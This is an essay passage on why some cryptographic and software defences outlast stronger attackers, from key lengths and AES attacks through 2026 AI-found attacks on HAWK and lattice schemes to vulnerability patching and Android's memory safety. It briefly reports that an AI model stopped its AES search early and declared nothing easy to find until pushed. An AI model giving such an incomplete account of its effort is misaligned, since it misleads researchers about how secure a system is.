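Someone with a 2,048-bit key could cancel a tenfold improvement like Lu's by adding about 140 bits, or 7% of the key's length. RSA has lasted for almost fifty years because its users have been able to lengthen their keys in this way. The keys its inventors first suggested, at about 200 digits, are now too easy to attack to be safe.

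### Why a poorer defender can stay ahead

The defender is even better off with a symmetric cipher. Each extra key bit doubles the number of keys that an exhaustive search must cover and adds almost no work for the user. An attacker with *B* times the budget can search *B* times as many keys, but the defender can offset this with log2(*B*) more bits, which is about 10 for a thousandfold advantage and 20 for a millionfold one.

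A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a DES key, so searching for one with the 1998 DES machine would take 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, times as long. A trillion copies of the machine would cost about 2,000 times the world's annual economic output and still need about 30 million years. Chips a million times faster would cut that to 30 years, but the user could respond by switching to a 256-bit key.

All this assumes that the attacker has nothing better to do than try keys. A shortcut that exploits the design's structure makes each added bit worth less, and a good enough shortcut makes it worth nothing:

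| Change | Extra work for the user | Extra work for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AES with a 256-bit key instead of a 128-bit one | about 1.4 times | about 3 × 10^38 times |
| RSA with a 2,048-bit key instead of a 1,024-bit one | up to 8 times | about a billion times |
| An invented scheme in which using and breaking a key both take *n*^3 steps, with *n* doubled | 8 times | 8 times |

AES repeats its scrambling step 14 times with a 256-bit key and 10 times with a 128-bit key, which explains the first row. The number field sieve is a partial shortcut for breaking RSA. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is no more secure than a 74-bit symmetric key. NIST recommends 3,072 bits of RSA to match a 128-bit symmetric key and 15,360 bits to match a 256-bit one. Going from 3,072 to 15,360 bits makes the key five times as long and decryption up to 125 times as slow, so RSA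 users do get ahead of attackers, but they need much more extra computation than AES users. Users of the invented scheme never get ahead, however long the key.

A defender therefore needs to know the attacker's best method more than the attacker's budget. Budgets are fairly easy to bound, since no one can spend more than the world produces, but there is no similar limit on ideas. Extrapolating from the cost of computing would not have predicted the attack that broke SIKE.

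### Twenty-five years of attacks on AES

AES became a US standard in 2001 and protects most encrypted traffic on the internet. By the usual definition, it has been broken since 2011. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes an attack that recovers a 128-bit key in about 2^126.1 operations, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. When The Register (2011) called the cipher broken, readers complained.

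The attack reduces the work of trying every key by a factor of less than four. However, it requires the key's owner to encrypt about 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing, some 5 × 10^27 bytes. Trying every key requires only a block or two, so it is the more practical method.

*Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) presents an attack on AES with a 256-bit key that takes 2^99.5 operations, far fewer than the 2^126.1 for the 128-bit key. The attack requires data encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen, which a sensible system prevents by picking its keys at random. Still, the result is a warning against judging a cipher by key length alone, because the way AES stretches the longer key makes this particular attack easier.

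A more informative measure is how many rounds, or repetitions of the scrambling step, an attack can break while saving a useful amount of work. For AES-128, that number was 7 of the 10 rounds when NIST chose the cipher, and it is still 7. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model made the best 7-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs 2^105 blocks of data chosen by the attacker and does not work on the full 10 rounds. The same work produced practical attacks on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent.

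The unbroken rounds are the cipher's safety margin. They also make every message slower to process, and an excessive margin can do harm. Bernstein gives the example of SHA-3, whose designers had to aim for 512-bit security against one kind of attack. No attacker will ever do 2^512 operations, but the requirement made SHA-3 slower, and some developers may have stayed with something weaker as a result.

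The security of a deployed cipher also depends on its implementation. During the AES contest, NIST wrongly accepted that the timing of table lookups in fast AES software would not reveal the key. The extra rounds give no protection against attacks that measure this timing. Bernstein notes that the mistake still causes security problems.

### What the survivors share

Cryptographers usually say that lasting designs are simple and open, have wide security margins, and have undergone long scrutiny. These traits are easy to find in AES, but a list based only on ciphers that lasted would also include any traits they shared with those that failed.

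Simplicity and openness do badly on this test. MD5 and SHA-1 were both public, and each fits on a few pages. *Disasters*, a 2014 web page from Cryptographic competitions, lists seven very simple protocols for identifying small devices, all descended from one called HB. Their designers published all seven, and cryptanalysts broke each one within a year. Secret designs, such as the KeeLoq cipher in wireless car keys, have a poor record too. Openness probably helps mainly by letting outsiders find flaws sooner, and does little to make a design good in the first place.

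Security margins are a better guide, but they can be measured only against published attacks, so they tend to look widest when a design is new. MD5 seemed to have plenty of margin in 1992. AES differs in that its margin has held steady for 25 years while many capable people tried to shrink it. Some of that scrutiny came because AES is widely used, but the failed attempts are still evidence of its strength.

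The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson argues in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that symmetric designs have lasted because they have almost no mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. A typical design mixes operations that do not fit together algebraically, such as adding numbers and flipping bits, until no description of the result is simpler than the computation itself. Public-key schemes cannot do this because they need some structure to let a public key undo or check what a private key did. That would explain why RSA needs such long keys and why so many post-quantum designs were broken by a single new idea.

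MD5 and SHA-1 count against this argument, because they were messy in the same way and were still broken by differential cryptanalysis, which traces how small changes to the input spread through the rounds. Aumasson would presumably answer that this method was new when MD5 appeared. Researchers have since explored it thoroughly, and the designers of AES built the cipher to resist it. On this view, messiness protects a design only once designers know the main methods of attack. Aumasson expects no further large classes of attack on symmetric designs. That is plausible, but similar forecasts have failed before.

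Starting with a list made before the outcome was clear partly avoids survivorship bias. NIST named five AES finalists in 1999 and five SHA-3 finalists in 2010. Apart from attacks that need specially related keys, such as the 2009 one on AES, no published attack on the full version of any of the ten, including the eight that lost, is more than a small factor faster than brute force. That record is far better than that of the post-quantum designs NIST kept after one round, and it suggests that AES's durability is not just luck. But ten is a small sample, and if each finalist had a 25% chance of failing, all ten would still survive about 6% of the time. The stream-cipher contest, also for symmetric designs, picked one winner that was broken within months.

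### Years of warning, and slow users

Most of these designs weakened gradually, so standards bodies usually had time to replace them. Researchers set factoring records partly to track this weakening, and SciTechDaily quotes Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, as saying that regular records are necessary to keep key-size recommendations up to date. Replacements were also often ready. For example, NIST had published SHA-1's successor, SHA-2, four years before Wang's attack on SHA-1.

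Users moved much more slowly. The US government withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after the 56-hour search, and allowed Triple DES until the end of 2023. Some certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, were still signing with MD5 in 2008, four years after the first collisions. That year, researchers used a collision to obtain a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. Flame, espionage software discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass off its code as Microsoft's. Browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only in early 2017, around the time of the first collision, and NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

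RSA keys show the same lag. McPherrin found that Netscape, then a leading web browser, shipped with a certificate authority's 512-bit key in March 1999. Researchers factored a number of that size five months later, and Netscape removed the key in 2002. In the meantime, anyone who could repeat the computation could have impersonated websites to Netscape's users.

Part of the reason is compatibility. A website that drops an old method immediately loses the visitors whose software supports nothing newer, whereas the attack may never come. In 2011 two researchers showed that they could steal login cookies protected by TLS 1.0, a version of the protocol that secures web connections. Other researchers had pointed out the underlying flaw by 2004, and TLS 1.1 had fixed it, but according to "Cryptographic competitions" almost all secure websites were still using the old version in 2014. Many wireless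 networks were still using WEP, even though a free program could recover its key in a few minutes.

Speed also gave engineers a reason to keep RC4, the cipher inside WEP, long after its weaknesses were public. RC4 needed fewer than 6 processor cycles per byte, while AES needed more than 10 on most machines.

The harm from switching late depends on what the cipher protects. Signatures are at risk only once someone can forge them, so a user who switches before then loses nothing. But an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them when an attack appears, and changing the cipher later doesn't protect the stored copies. A message that must stay secret for 30 years needs a cipher that will last 30 years from the day of sending, which is longer than AES has existed.

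## What happened when attackers became much more capable

Most of the attacks described so far came from researchers with about the same training and tools as the designers. People who worry about alignment usually have in mind the harder case of a system much more capable than the people who built its safeguards. Cryptographers have never knowingly faced an opponent like that, but they have dealt with attackers who gained a large advantage in one respect. In the 1970s the advantage was secret knowledge. Since 1994 it has been the prospect of quantum computers, and in 2026 AI models began to find attacks themselves.

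### What IBM and the NSA knew

When IBM designed DES in the 1970s, its team already knew about differential cryptanalysis, which nobody published until 1990 and which was later used to break MD5. The attacker compares pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. An ideal cipher would make the resulting differences unpredictable, but in a real cipher some patterns of difference survive a round more often than they should, which leaks information about the key.

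Designers can resist the method by making such patterns rare and adding rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern has a 1 in 8 chance of surviving each round. It will survive eight rounds in about one pair of messages in 17 million, and sixteen rounds in about one in 280 trillion. Doubling the rounds squares the number of pairs the attacker needs, while only doubling the user's work.

DES passes data through eight small lookup tables in each of its 16 rounds. IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables. It had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, and many outsiders suspected that the agency had planted a weakness. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, found that the tables made DES stronger. Their attack on the full cipher needed 2^47 blocks of chosen text, about a petabyte,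 encrypted under one key. The attack would have been far easier if the tables had been random. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, confirmed that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers.

One cipher vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis was FEAL, which engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987 as a faster alternative to DES. An attacker who could choose about 2,000 blocks and see their encryptions could break the eight-round version. For several years, anyone who knew the technique, which was still secret, could have attacked FEAL far more easily than its designers thought possible. DES resisted the technique because its designers knew about it.

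Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, is a better test of DES because nothing in the design suggests that IBM had planned for it. The attack needs about nine trillion (2^43) blocks, one-sixteenth as many as differential cryptanalysis but still far too many for most attackers. The 16 rounds therefore gave some protection even against a method that IBM had apparently not foreseen.

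The NSA's advice on key length was less helpful. The agency persuaded IBM that 56 bits were enough, so although DES was strong against clever attacks, it was weak against anyone who could afford enough computers to try every key.

Secret advantages in cryptanalysis continued after DES. Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI analysed the forged signature in the Flame espionage software and found an unpublished variant of the MD5 collision attack.

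### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which would break RSA. His algorithm would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method. Most secure internet connections have relied on one or both of these methods.

Both involve arithmetic that eventually repeats in a cycle. Anyone who can find the length of the right cycle can compute the private key, and a quantum computer can find that length efficiently. The number of operations grows roughly as the cube of the key's length. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 2.7 billion, or 2^31, of the most demanding operations. Against the best known method on ordinary computers, the same key has about 112 bits of security, which means that breaking it would take about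 2^112 operations.

A longer RSA key would not restore the owner's advantage against a quantum computer, because the owner's work grows at about the same rate as the attacker's. Against such an attacker, RSA is no better than the invented scheme whose users never get ahead of attackers. This is why the half-joking proposal to keep using RSA needed keys of about a terabyte.

Quantum computers would weaken symmetric ciphers much less. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, so it would find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. A machine that did a million steps a second would need about 585,000 years. Because the steps have to be done one after another, splitting the search among a million such machines would make it only 1,000 times as fast. Users who want more protection can switch to a 256-bit key, which raises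 the number of steps to about 2^128.

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to run either attack on keys in use, but estimates of the size needed have fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, working for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits working for less than a week, mostly by improving the method.

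Defenders have had more than thirty years' warning and have acted slowly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order has moved the US government's deadline for replacing vulnerable methods from 2035 to 2030. Encryption on the web is further along. According to Martin, about 70% of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber, usually together with an older method.

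### How Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK

The AI-assisted factoring records of 2026 came from running a known method more efficiently. In July, however, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks.

The more serious one was on HAWK, one of the nine signature schemes in the third round of NIST's latest contest. HAWK's designers had hidden a highly regular lattice with a transformation, so that an attacker would have to recognize the transformed lattice. Mythos found a symmetry in the lattice that no one had exploited. Earlier work had proved that a symmetry of this kind would allow an attack if someone could find one efficiently, but had left open whether anyone could do so for HAWK.

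Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the model on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

The expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If the operations were similar, 2^64 of them would have taken the same server about 28,000 years.

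Anthropic describes the attack as halving the effective key size, which is only roughly true of the versions people have measured. The attack reduced the security of HAWK-256 from 64 bits to 38. For the larger HAWK-512, Aumasson estimates at most 108 bits of security, and speculatively as few as 81, down from a target of 128. He considers the attack on HAWK-512 impractical, but it is a break by the usual definition.

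SC Media wrote on 29 July, a day after the announcement, that HAWK was still a candidate in the contest, but in August, Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reported that the team had withdrawn it. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said the team had knowingly pushed for speed and gone "one step too far".

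It is less clear how far the model outdid human experts. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one with Ludo Pulles, thinks they had only one modest step left. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Ducas thinks the harder part is finding the right direction, which people had already done.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, agrees in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, but he finds this more worrying. He points out that the attack extends well-known tools that were available to anyone, yet nobody had put them together during HAWK's two years of expert review. Other designs may also be vulnerable to untried combinations of known tools, and a model can look for these without getting bored or needing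 to build a career on the result.

This evidence suggests that the model's advantage in July came more from the amount of competent work it could do than from deeper insight. That matters because the field has too few cryptanalysts. At $100,000 each, searches like the one on HAWK would have cost about $7 million for all 69 entries to the first post-quantum contest, though most might have found nothing.

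### Larger gains on less studied ciphers

Anthropic also tried the model on symmetric ciphers. Nearly all of the results concern versions with fewer rounds than people use:

| Target | Before | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen blocks | the same amount of data, but 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work | under 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
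| Serpent, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions | a practical attack |
| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | various published attacks | less than 10 times better |

AES is the most studied cipher in the table, and the model reduced the work needed to attack a shortened version by only 8 to 10 bits. On LEA, which has had much less attention, the attack went from infeasible to routine, though it still covers 11 fewer rounds than the full cipher has. This supports Anthropic's expectation that models will find the most weaknesses in the many ciphers that few experts have examined closely.

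Aumasson thinks the most significant finding about AES may be that Mythos found no stronger attack. How strongly this supports AES's security depends on how thoroughly the model searched. In its first runs it stopped early and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied block cipher. A researcher had to send several messages telling it to look for something new and not to switch to an easier target. Three days later it had the main idea for its attack. If the researcher had accepted the first report, the lack of an attack would have looked like evidence that AES was secure, even though the model had barely searched.

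Green and Aumasson both expect symmetric ciphers to hold. Green compares designing one to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, after which extra intelligence doesn't help much in getting it out. Aumasson adds that cryptanalysts often find useful patterns by experiment, without understanding why they exist, so there is a limit to what a model can do by reasoning alone. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't rule it out, because models can also run experiments, as Mythos did throughout its work on AES.

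The AES work also suggests that checking an attack may become harder than finding one. The model took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. The attack on HAWK-256 was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the right key.

### Four papers about lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with an unreleased version of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on the type of lattice problem behind two of NIST's main standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

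Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes CIRG as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. That is vastly more work than the best earlier attacks require, and nobody could carry those out either, so ML-KEM users are no easier to attack than before.

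The result matters because of how the cost grows. The standards use structured lattices, in which large blocks of numbers follow a simple algebraic pattern that saves space and time. Let *n* be the size of each block. With a fixed number of blocks, and leaving out smaller factors, the attack takes about

*n*^(*c* log *n*) = 2^(*c* (log *n*)²)

operations, where the logarithm is to base 2 and *c* is a constant. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises (log *n*)² from 64 to 81, so the security level rises by only 27%. Against the best earlier attacks it would roughly double.

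The standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, which increases the exponent much faster. At that size the formula gives 2^(64*c*), so if the attack takes more than 2^1000 operations, *c* is more than 15. It would have to fall to about 2 for the attack to take 2^128 operations. CIRG expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will ever make the standards easier to break. Using such improvements would also require a large quantum computer.

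CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes that use unstructured lattices. Unstructured schemes are slower, but they give an attacker less structure to exploit. CIRG counts the results as meaningful evidence in favour of these schemes.

Its main advice is to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer operations. It also recommends that users choose the highest security level that is practical for them, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. It advises standards bodies to approve more kinds of design, even less efficient ones, and AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, outsiders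 cannot tell whether a cipher survived because it is strong or because the search was short, as the first AES runs show.

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan thinks they are more likely to expose data by changing keys in a hurry than by waiting. Otto reports that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards, though it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

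A month earlier, in October, an OpenAI model had overturned an even more basic belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve as it gets larger. This had even less practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility until a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, which no computer could store. Cryptographers have usually treated such beliefs as safe. Two of them were overturned within five weeks, but neither result made anyone's messages easier to read.

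### The undisclosed discovery of December 2026

The next announcement may matter more in practice. On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but did not name the affected systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

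Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Prince spoke one day after Martin dismissed rumours that RSA had been broken, and he did not say that anyone had broken either method.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, while accepting RSA and a 384-bit curve as stopgaps. He infers that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

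Hurst (2026) is less convinced in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified the 384-bit curve and long RSA keys, so the new advice would have included them with or without an attack. This weakens Valsorda's main clue, though it does not explain why the agencies mentioned a discovery. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

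NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) says that most people who know about the unpublished discovery have apparently promised to keep it secret. As in the 1970s, a small group knows of a weakness that the public cannot examine, but this time the authorities have told people that it exists and what to use instead.

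If Valsorda is right, AI has already undermined one of the most trusted assumptions in public-key cryptography, and Aumasson's broader forecast that language models will not break any established scheme is wrong. This would not disprove Aumasson's argument about symmetric ciphers, because elliptic curves have the kind of structure he thinks an attacker can exploit.

### Which defences held

Symmetric ciphers with plenty of spare rounds resisted stronger attackers best. The extra rounds helped DES even against a method its designers apparently had not planned for. But other symmetric designs, including FEAL and MD5, failed against methods their designers did not understand well enough.

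Public-key schemes did worse, because a more capable attacker may understand the structure they depend on better than the designer did. The risk seems to grow when designers add more structure for speed, as HAWK's designers did. The less efficient alternatives that CIRG calls for would give up some of that speed but give attackers fewer ways to break them.

One way to prepare for attacks nobody has thought of yet is to combine two schemes, so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent, but still 10% if one discovery would break both. ML-KEM is usually paired with an elliptic-curve scheme, which relies on different mathematics, so one discovery is less likely to break both. But a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve scheme, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the data.

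The defenders were also lucky in who found most of these attacks. The NSA wanted DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, Shor published his algorithm decades before anyone could run it, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the problem a month before making it public. The makers of Flame told nobody, and researchers learned of their method only by catching the software. Nobody can tell from the published record how many other attackers have kept discoveries secret.

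## The contest between attackers and defenders of software

Most attackers get in through mistakes in ordinary programs, such as browsers, mail servers and phone software, rather than by breaking the cipher. The attacks on SIKE left nothing worth repairing, but programmers can usually fix a flawed program and send the fix to everyone who uses it. They have done this for decades, so we can check whether it makes software harder to attack.

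### From mistake to repair

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, divide the life of a vulnerability into six events. A maker releases a program that contains a flaw, and someone later discovers the flaw. An attacker may then exploit it (use it to break in). Someone announces the flaw, the maker publishes a patch (a correction to the faulty code), and each user installs the patch. The announcement and the patch usually come out together. Some users install a patch within hours and others take years, so a flaw that one company closed long ago may still be open at another.

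The pattern of break-ins through a software flaw depends on who finds the flaw first. The security engineer Eric Rescorla compares two cases in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* If a researcher finds the flaw and tells the maker, attackers learn about it only from the announcement. Break-ins then climb as tools for exploiting it spread, and fall as users install the patch or attackers move on to newer flaws. If an attacker finds it first, break-ins happen in secret until a victim notices. The flaw then becomes public, and the same rise and fall follows.

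Publishing a patch therefore has a cost, because it alerts attackers to a flaw that most machines still have. Let *S* be the harm done in the secret phase, *P* the harm done in the public phase, and *p* the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw if the researcher had kept quiet. Reporting it reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*.

If secret break-ins do a quarter as much harm as public ones, reporting a flaw does more good than harm only when *p*, the chance that someone else will find it, is above 80%. That is plausible for a program with only a few flaws left, since the next person to look will probably find the same ones. If the program has thousands, two searchers will seldom find the same flaw, and reporting one does more harm than good. Automatic updates have since reduced *P*, the harm from public break-ins, for phones and browsers, which strengthens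 the case for reporting. But the value of searching for flaws still depends on whether the searching uses them up.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Rescorla doubted that it does. Using a US government database, he examined one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, each with 39 to 111 known flaws. If the flaws were running out, people should have found fewer as each program aged, but none of the four showed a clear decline. He also grouped 1,391 flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate at which people found that year's flaws.

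Three of the four trend lines did slope downwards, though, and with so few flaws per program, only a steep decline would have stood out from the noise. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) had better data on a more promising case, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each flaw back through old versions of the code to find when it first appeared. People reported 140 flaws in the seven and a half years to November 2005, and 87 of them were already in the code when that period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

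Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data acceptably. It estimated that people were finding one old flaw every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that they had found about two-thirds of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 40 still in the code after more than seven years of unusually careful work.

A falling rate can also mean that fewer people are looking, and nobody recorded how much effort went into the search. For example, people found fewer vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, when the project was neglected. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone read private data from a server's memory, and the project attracted money and attention. By the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), its developers were making three times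 as many changes a month, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser, for a total of almost 1,900 flaws. In both programs the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time, but newly written code showed no steady improvement. Half of OpenBSD's flaws survived for more than 477 days and a tenth for more than 7.3 years, so the newest versions look safer than they are because people have not yet had time to find their flaws. Older versions, whose flaws people have had time to find, also improved. Repairs seem to make old code safer while developers keep adding new mistakes.

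Attackers' own stocks of flaws provide a different kind of evidence. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and the exploits written for them between 2002 and 2016. Federal Times reported that 40% of the zero-days were still unknown to the public, that the zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average, and that the median time to write a working exploit was 22 days. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

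Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that outsiders had found only about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws after a year. If outsiders search more or less at random, they find about one in 18 of all such flaws each year, so a year of repairs barely reduces an attacker's supply. The low rate also makes Rescorla's condition hard to meet. With *p* at 5.7%, reporting a flaw is worthwhile within the year only if secret break-ins do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones.

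The RAND figures are rough and do not fit any simple model, since a constant rate of 5.7% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years. All the flaws came from one group, and Ablon (2017), in slides about *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average life was closer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while people who want governments to disclose their zero-days worry more about rival spies finding the same flaws in secret.

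On balance, finding flaws does reduce the number left to find, but slowly. Even in OpenBSD, reports of old flaws took more than seven years to fall by half.

### Removing a whole kind of flaw

Changing the programming language can prevent a whole kind of flaw that patches would remove one at a time. C and C++ programmers have to manage memory by hand. A mistake can make the program write past the end of the memory it reserved, or keep using memory it has already released, and an attacker who controls what gets written there can often take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent nearly all such mistakes automatically.

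Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024. Memory-safety vulnerabilities made up 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share below 20% for 2025.

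Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so the speed of the fall needs explaining. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the share still present after *t* years is about

*e*^(−*t*/λ).

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as Google assumed in its simulation, five-year-old code has about a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. When developers write new code safely, they stop adding flaws, and ordinary patching gradually removes the old ones. Google had already tried patching, features that make flaws harder to exploit, and automated searches for flaws. It found all three useful, but they cost money indefinitely and never reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

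Google acknowledges that the correlation does not prove the new languages caused the fall, and it was also hardening the old code at the time. The share of memory flaws also seems to have fallen partly because other kinds of vulnerability increased. Dividing the counts by the shares suggests that Android had about 70 of these other vulnerabilities in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. Attackers still have many flaws to exploit, although Google says memory flaws tend to be more severe and attackers are more likely to use them.

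The evidence for Rust itself is stronger. Vander Stoep reports that developers have found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's approximately five million lines of Rust, and that they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, but age could hardly explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

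Some memory flaws remain possible because operating systems need some code that Rust cannot fully check. Programmers mark this code as unsafe, and it makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code. In November 2026, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported that a Microsoft team using AI tools had found memory flaws in Rust's core libraries, including some that ordinary safe code could trigger. But those libraries are far smaller than all the programs that depend on them combined, so they are easier to search thoroughly.

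This is probably the clearest success in software security, short of a machine-checked proof that a program is correct, but it covers only one kind of flaw. Google fixed 216 Android flaws in November 2026, including one that let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything (The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026).

### Why most weak systems escape attack

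Most people suffer serious break-ins surprisingly rarely, given how many flaws software has. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, tries to explain why. Most real attackers choose among huge numbers of possible victims and need a method that pays on average across everyone they try it on. Security textbooks usually describe one attacker who concentrates on one victim, so that any weakness is fatal.

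AI could expose more people to attack by lowering the cost of each attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs $1 per person to attempt, works on one person in 1,000 and brings in $200 when it works. An attacker would spend $1,000 to earn $200, so nobody attacks. The one vulnerable person is safe only because attacking the other 999 costs too much. If the cost of an attempt falls to 10 cents, the attacker spends $100 to earn $200, and every vulnerable person becomes a target even though their computers have not changed.

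Attackers have other reasons to hold back. Thieves can go to prison, and governments may retaliate against foreign spies. Using a zero-day also risks losing it, because a victim who notices the attack can report the flaw to the software's maker. The exploit might otherwise last for years, so attackers have reason to save it for important targets.

Anderson stressed in his 2001 paper that defenders respond to incentives too. When a customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in America but on the customer in Britain. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they had reason to spend the money well.

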